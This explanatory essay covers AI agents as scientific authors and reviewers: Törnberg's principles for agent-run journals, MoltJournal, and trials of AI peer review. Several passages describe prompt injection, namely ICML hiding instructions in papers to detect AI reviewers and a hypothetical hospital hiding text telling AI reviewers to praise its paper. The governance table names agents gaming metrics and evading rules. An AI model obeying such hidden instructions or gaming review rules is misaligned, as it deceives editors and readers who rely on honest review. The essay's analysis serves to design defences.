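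Reviewers use AI too. Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, reports that nearly 40 percent of the journal's reviews now contain some AI-generated text. Gartenberg and colleagues found that such reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human ones, with more on theory and less on data.

Using agents as reviewers raises two familiar problems. Three agents that approve a paper may all have missed the same mistake. A careless agent also has no reputation to lose, and its owner can delete it and start another.

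### More success for scientists, on fewer topics

Even good papers can make science worse overall if they concentrate in the same areas. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this concentration in 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total.

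Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first research project after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

To measure how much ground the papers covered, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered less ground in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields, and they clustered where data were plentiful.

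They also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. This happened 22 percent less when the earlier work used AI. For example, fifty teams might each improve on the same AI system for finding blood clots without reading one another's papers, and some would then repeat work that others had already done.

The 4.63 percent figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. It does not mean that the range of topics across all of science shrank by 4.63 percent, which would be implausible when so few papers used AI. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from those who don't, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predate AI agents. Their results still suggest a conflict that agents could make worse, because a scientist benefits from an extra paper on a popular topic, while neglecting other topics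 harms everyone.

### Seven principles for a research journal

Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions whose members are AI agents, and illustrates them with scientific publishing. The principles are based partly on Ostrom's work on shared resources and Campbell's work on testing reforms. In the table, an operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent.

| Principle | Rule for a journal | Failure it addresses | How it can go wrong |
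|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend credits to submit papers | Everyone writes papers and too few review them | Shallow reviews, operators who approve each other's papers, and newcomers who can't get in |
| Accountable authority | Agents earn editorial roles through good work, editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal | Biased editors whom nobody can challenge | Editors chase their performance scores, early editors entrench themselves, and appeals repeat the original bias |
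| Separate functions | Editors judge whether a claim is sound apart from how much attention it deserves | Replications and negative results go unpublished | Operators submit masses of sound but trivial papers |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and report before seeing each other's views | Shared errors and premature agreement | One operator poses as several, or disguises which model it uses |
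| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and the journal rewards replications and well-founded challenges | Later papers build on mistakes | Operators file pointless or tactical challenges |
| Human direction | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents become good at pursuing goals that nobody approved | Agents pursue what the journal can measure and neglect unexpected discoveries |
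| Learning and adaptation | The journal tests its rules, watches how agents respond and revises them | Rules have effects that nobody intended | Agents develop informal habits that get around the rules |

Törnberg doesn't name a specific abuse of the rules on separate functions and independent perspectives, so the last column's entries for those two are inferred from the designs. He treats the principles as hypotheses to test, since institutions that work for people may fail for agents. The principles can also conflict. For example, recording every decision publicly makes editors accountable, but it also shows agents what editors like and may help the agents collude.

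### One paper's path through the journal

Suppose a hospital's AI agent analyses records from 40 hospitals and writes a paper claiming that night clinics reduce emergency admissions by 12 percent. The hospital wants to publish the paper in a journal built on Törnberg's principles.

**Earning the right to submit.** If every paper needs three reviews and one editorial decision, and each earns one credit, a submission should require four credits. An operator whose agents write 100 papers a month then has to supply 400 reviews and decisions in that time, so reviewing keeps pace with writing however fast the agents work. The hospital is new and has no credits, so its agent must review other papers first. The journal has to check at least a sample of those reviews, or the hospital could earn its credits with four polite, one-paragraph reviews that have no substance.

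ICML already has a rule like this for people, since it requires qualified authors to review. In 2026 it banned some reviewers from using AI and rejected 497 submissions because 398 author-reviewers had broken the ban. The organisers caught these reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers that told any AI system reading them to include two unusual phrases in its output.

The hospital could also hide instructions in its paper for AI reviewers to praise it, so the journal needs to remove hidden text before sending reviewers anything.

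**Separate reviews.** The journal chooses three reviewing agents from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each submits its report before it can see the others. In the experiments on combining judgements, mixing model families removed only some of the shared errors, so giving reviewers different tasks would also help. One could rerun the analysis from the original records while another looks for studies with contrary results. In this case, one reviewer notices that the hospital's agent ignored how ill patients were when they arrived.

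**Soundness before importance.** The editor first checks only whether the evidence supports the claim. It does not, because the groups of patients may not have been equally ill, which was also the flaw in the earlier example about admission rates. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that hospitals with night clinics had fewer emergency admissions. The agent revises the paper to make that claim, and the journal publishes it.

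A traditional journal might have rejected the weaker claim as dull, because it had limited space and wanted papers that people would read. Here, a separate assessment of importance determines only how prominently the paper appears in rankings and searches. A later study that found no difference between hospitals would be added to the record on the same terms.

*PaperCritic* (2026) describes an AI reviewer built specifically to find problems with a paper's soundness. The paper warns against using the system's reviews as the only basis for accepting papers.

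If the editor had rejected the revised paper, the hospital could have appealed to someone independent of both the editor and the reviewers. The journal would keep a record of the editor's original reasons and the outcome of the appeal. If appeals often overturned an editor's decisions, that editor would lose authority.

**Correction after publication.** Eight months later, another operator's agent finds that three of the hospitals counted some patients twice, and it earns credit for the challenge. The journal keeps the paper in its archive but changes the status of the claim and flags every later paper that relied on the figure. The journal also records which model did each part of the work, so if a model caused the double counting by misreading one type of hospital record, the journal can look for the same mistake in all of that model's other work.

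The hospital remains responsible for its agent throughout. Credits and penalties have to belong to operators, because most of these rules would fail if the hospital could escape a bad record by registering a new agent.

### MoltJournal

Törnberg has built such a journal, called MoltJournal, in which agents submit and review papers directly through software. It implements the first five principles in the table. Its rules are in a versioned document that agents can read, and a public log records the agents' actions and the editors' decisions. Törnberg runs the journal himself as a non-profit experiment.

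Törnberg reports no results from MoltJournal yet. The journal is evidence that someone can turn these principles into working software, but not that they produce better research. A useful first test would be the matched-population experiment with planted errors described earlier. Because Törnberg designed both the principles and the journal, somebody else would ideally choose the errors and count how many the reviewers find.

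Alignment journal, a planned journal for AI alignment research, is also developing tools for a review process in which AI plays a growing part.

### Trials of AI reviewers

All of this depends on whether AI systems review well. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, AI systems were both authors and reviewers. Törnberg takes this as evidence that agents can fill these roles, but not as evidence that the rules borrowed from human science suit them.

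AI reviewers can be too generous. *Research Analysis* finds that they scored papers about one point higher on average than human reviewers of the same papers. It also finds that AI reviewers' stated confidence is useless, and suggests treating disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. That is sensible, but their agreement would still be weak evidence that a paper is sound.

The most favourable results come from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 draft papers by university faculty and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well for detailed, constructive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft using the same instructions. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which.

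*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI and human peer reviews and preferred the AI review every time. It still preferred the AI reviews after King and Worthington had the human ones rewritten in the AI's style, which suggests that it wasn't simply favouring AI prose. Three former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and no invented sources.

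Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the method flawed. One clear limit is that King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers. Their human reviewers were also trying to help colleagues improve drafts, whereas a journal's reviewers have to decide whether to trust a paper, sometimes when its author is trying to fool them.

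Other comparisons conflict. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and papers, and either difference could explain the conflict.

The largest real-world trial was at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations.

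In a voluntary survey, participants rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor problems. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. These results favour using both human and AI reviews. But only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and the conference had no comparison group of papers without AI reviews.

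ICML ran a randomised trial in 2026 that tested rules for reviewers' use of AI, not AI reviewers themselves. One rule banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban.

| Outcome | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
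|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of a review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The rules made almost no difference to decisions. Kim and colleagues also compared reviewers of the same paper who were randomly assigned different rules, and again found almost identical scores.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 percent of those with limited permission admitted a use that was explicitly forbidden. The true rates could be higher, since the survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught. The rules still changed behaviour. Among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, detection software classed 48 percent of reviews as human-written, compared with 35 percent among those allowed limited use. The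 trial suggests that a journal gains little from a ban it can't enforce, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI systems did the judging.

Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at the ICLR conference. An AI system commented on some reviewers' drafts, and 27 percent of those reviewers revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had received AI comments found them more informative. People still do the reviewing in this modest use of AI, and the evidence for it is better than for most uses.

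None of these trials followed accepted papers to see whether their findings held up, which would take years. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) suggests a quicker test, in which a journal randomly chooses which reviewers receive an AI report and compares how much reviewers disagree under different policies. Gans adds that a report can influence reviewers even if it arrives after they finish, because they may skip whatever they expect the AI to check. Less disagreement could also mean that all the reviewers had adopted the AI's mistake, so a journal should include some papers with planted errors.

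### What journals could change now

King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official prompt for AI review. As Turner describes the proposal, authors would revise their paper until they were satisfied with the AI's comments, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor could run a second AI review with a private prompt, call in human reviewers for hard cases, and make the decision.

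This would save reviewers from pointing out mistakes that authors could have fixed themselves. Authors would also learn to write for the public prompt. The private prompt protects against that only if it checks different things. If both prompts used the same model, a paper that exploited a blind spot in that model might pass both.

The danger grows if many journals use the same model. If one journal's reviewers reject an unusual idea, its author can now try another journal with different reviewers. If every journal used the same AI reviewer, it could reject the idea every time, which would add to the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviews.

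*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that the usefulness of a stand-in measure for research quality depends on what it is meant to reveal and what the person using it will decide. An AI review that is excellent for improving a draft may be a poor guide to whether doctors should change how they treat patients.

For now, the evidence best supports giving AI reviews to authors before submission and to editors as an extra check for errors. Human reviewers should record their own views before they see the AI's report. Turner argues that an accountable person should still decide whether a sound paper matters enough to publish, because that is a judgement about what a field should read.

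### Mathematics and the purpose of research

Checking is less of an obstacle in mathematics. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so even a careless agent can't get a false proof accepted if the formal statement means what people think it means. Mathematicians still disagree about whether AI is helping their field, because they disagree about its purpose.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A famous problem is valuable partly because people develop new ideas while working on it. If an agent produces a correct proof that nobody can follow, mathematicians learn that the statement is true but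 may not learn why, or what else the method could prove.

The medallists' argument is weaker when people mainly need the answer. An engineer who relies on a theorem may care only that it is true. People can also study an AI proof afterwards and extract ideas from it, as they do with difficult human proofs. But they have less reason to do that slow work if universities and companies reward only the first solution. A journal could, for example, give separate credit to someone who explains a verified proof well enough for other mathematicians to use its method on a new problem.

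This is a disagreement about goals, so better reviewing can't settle it. Under Törnberg's principle of human direction, people would have to decide how much they value solutions relative to explanations. Mathematicians have an obvious claim to take part in that decision, and so do the people who fund and use mathematics.

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should get credit for work done with AI. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

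Readers have traditionally relied on an author's name to know who had the ideas, who deserves the reward, and who will answer for mistakes. When AI does some of the research, these may no longer be the same person or organisation. Claude may find a proof, but it can't answer for an error the way a mathematician or a company can. Journals can fix this without first settling the dispute over credit, by requiring every paper to state which model did what, which person or organisation is accountable, and who, if anyone, understands the result well enough to explain it.
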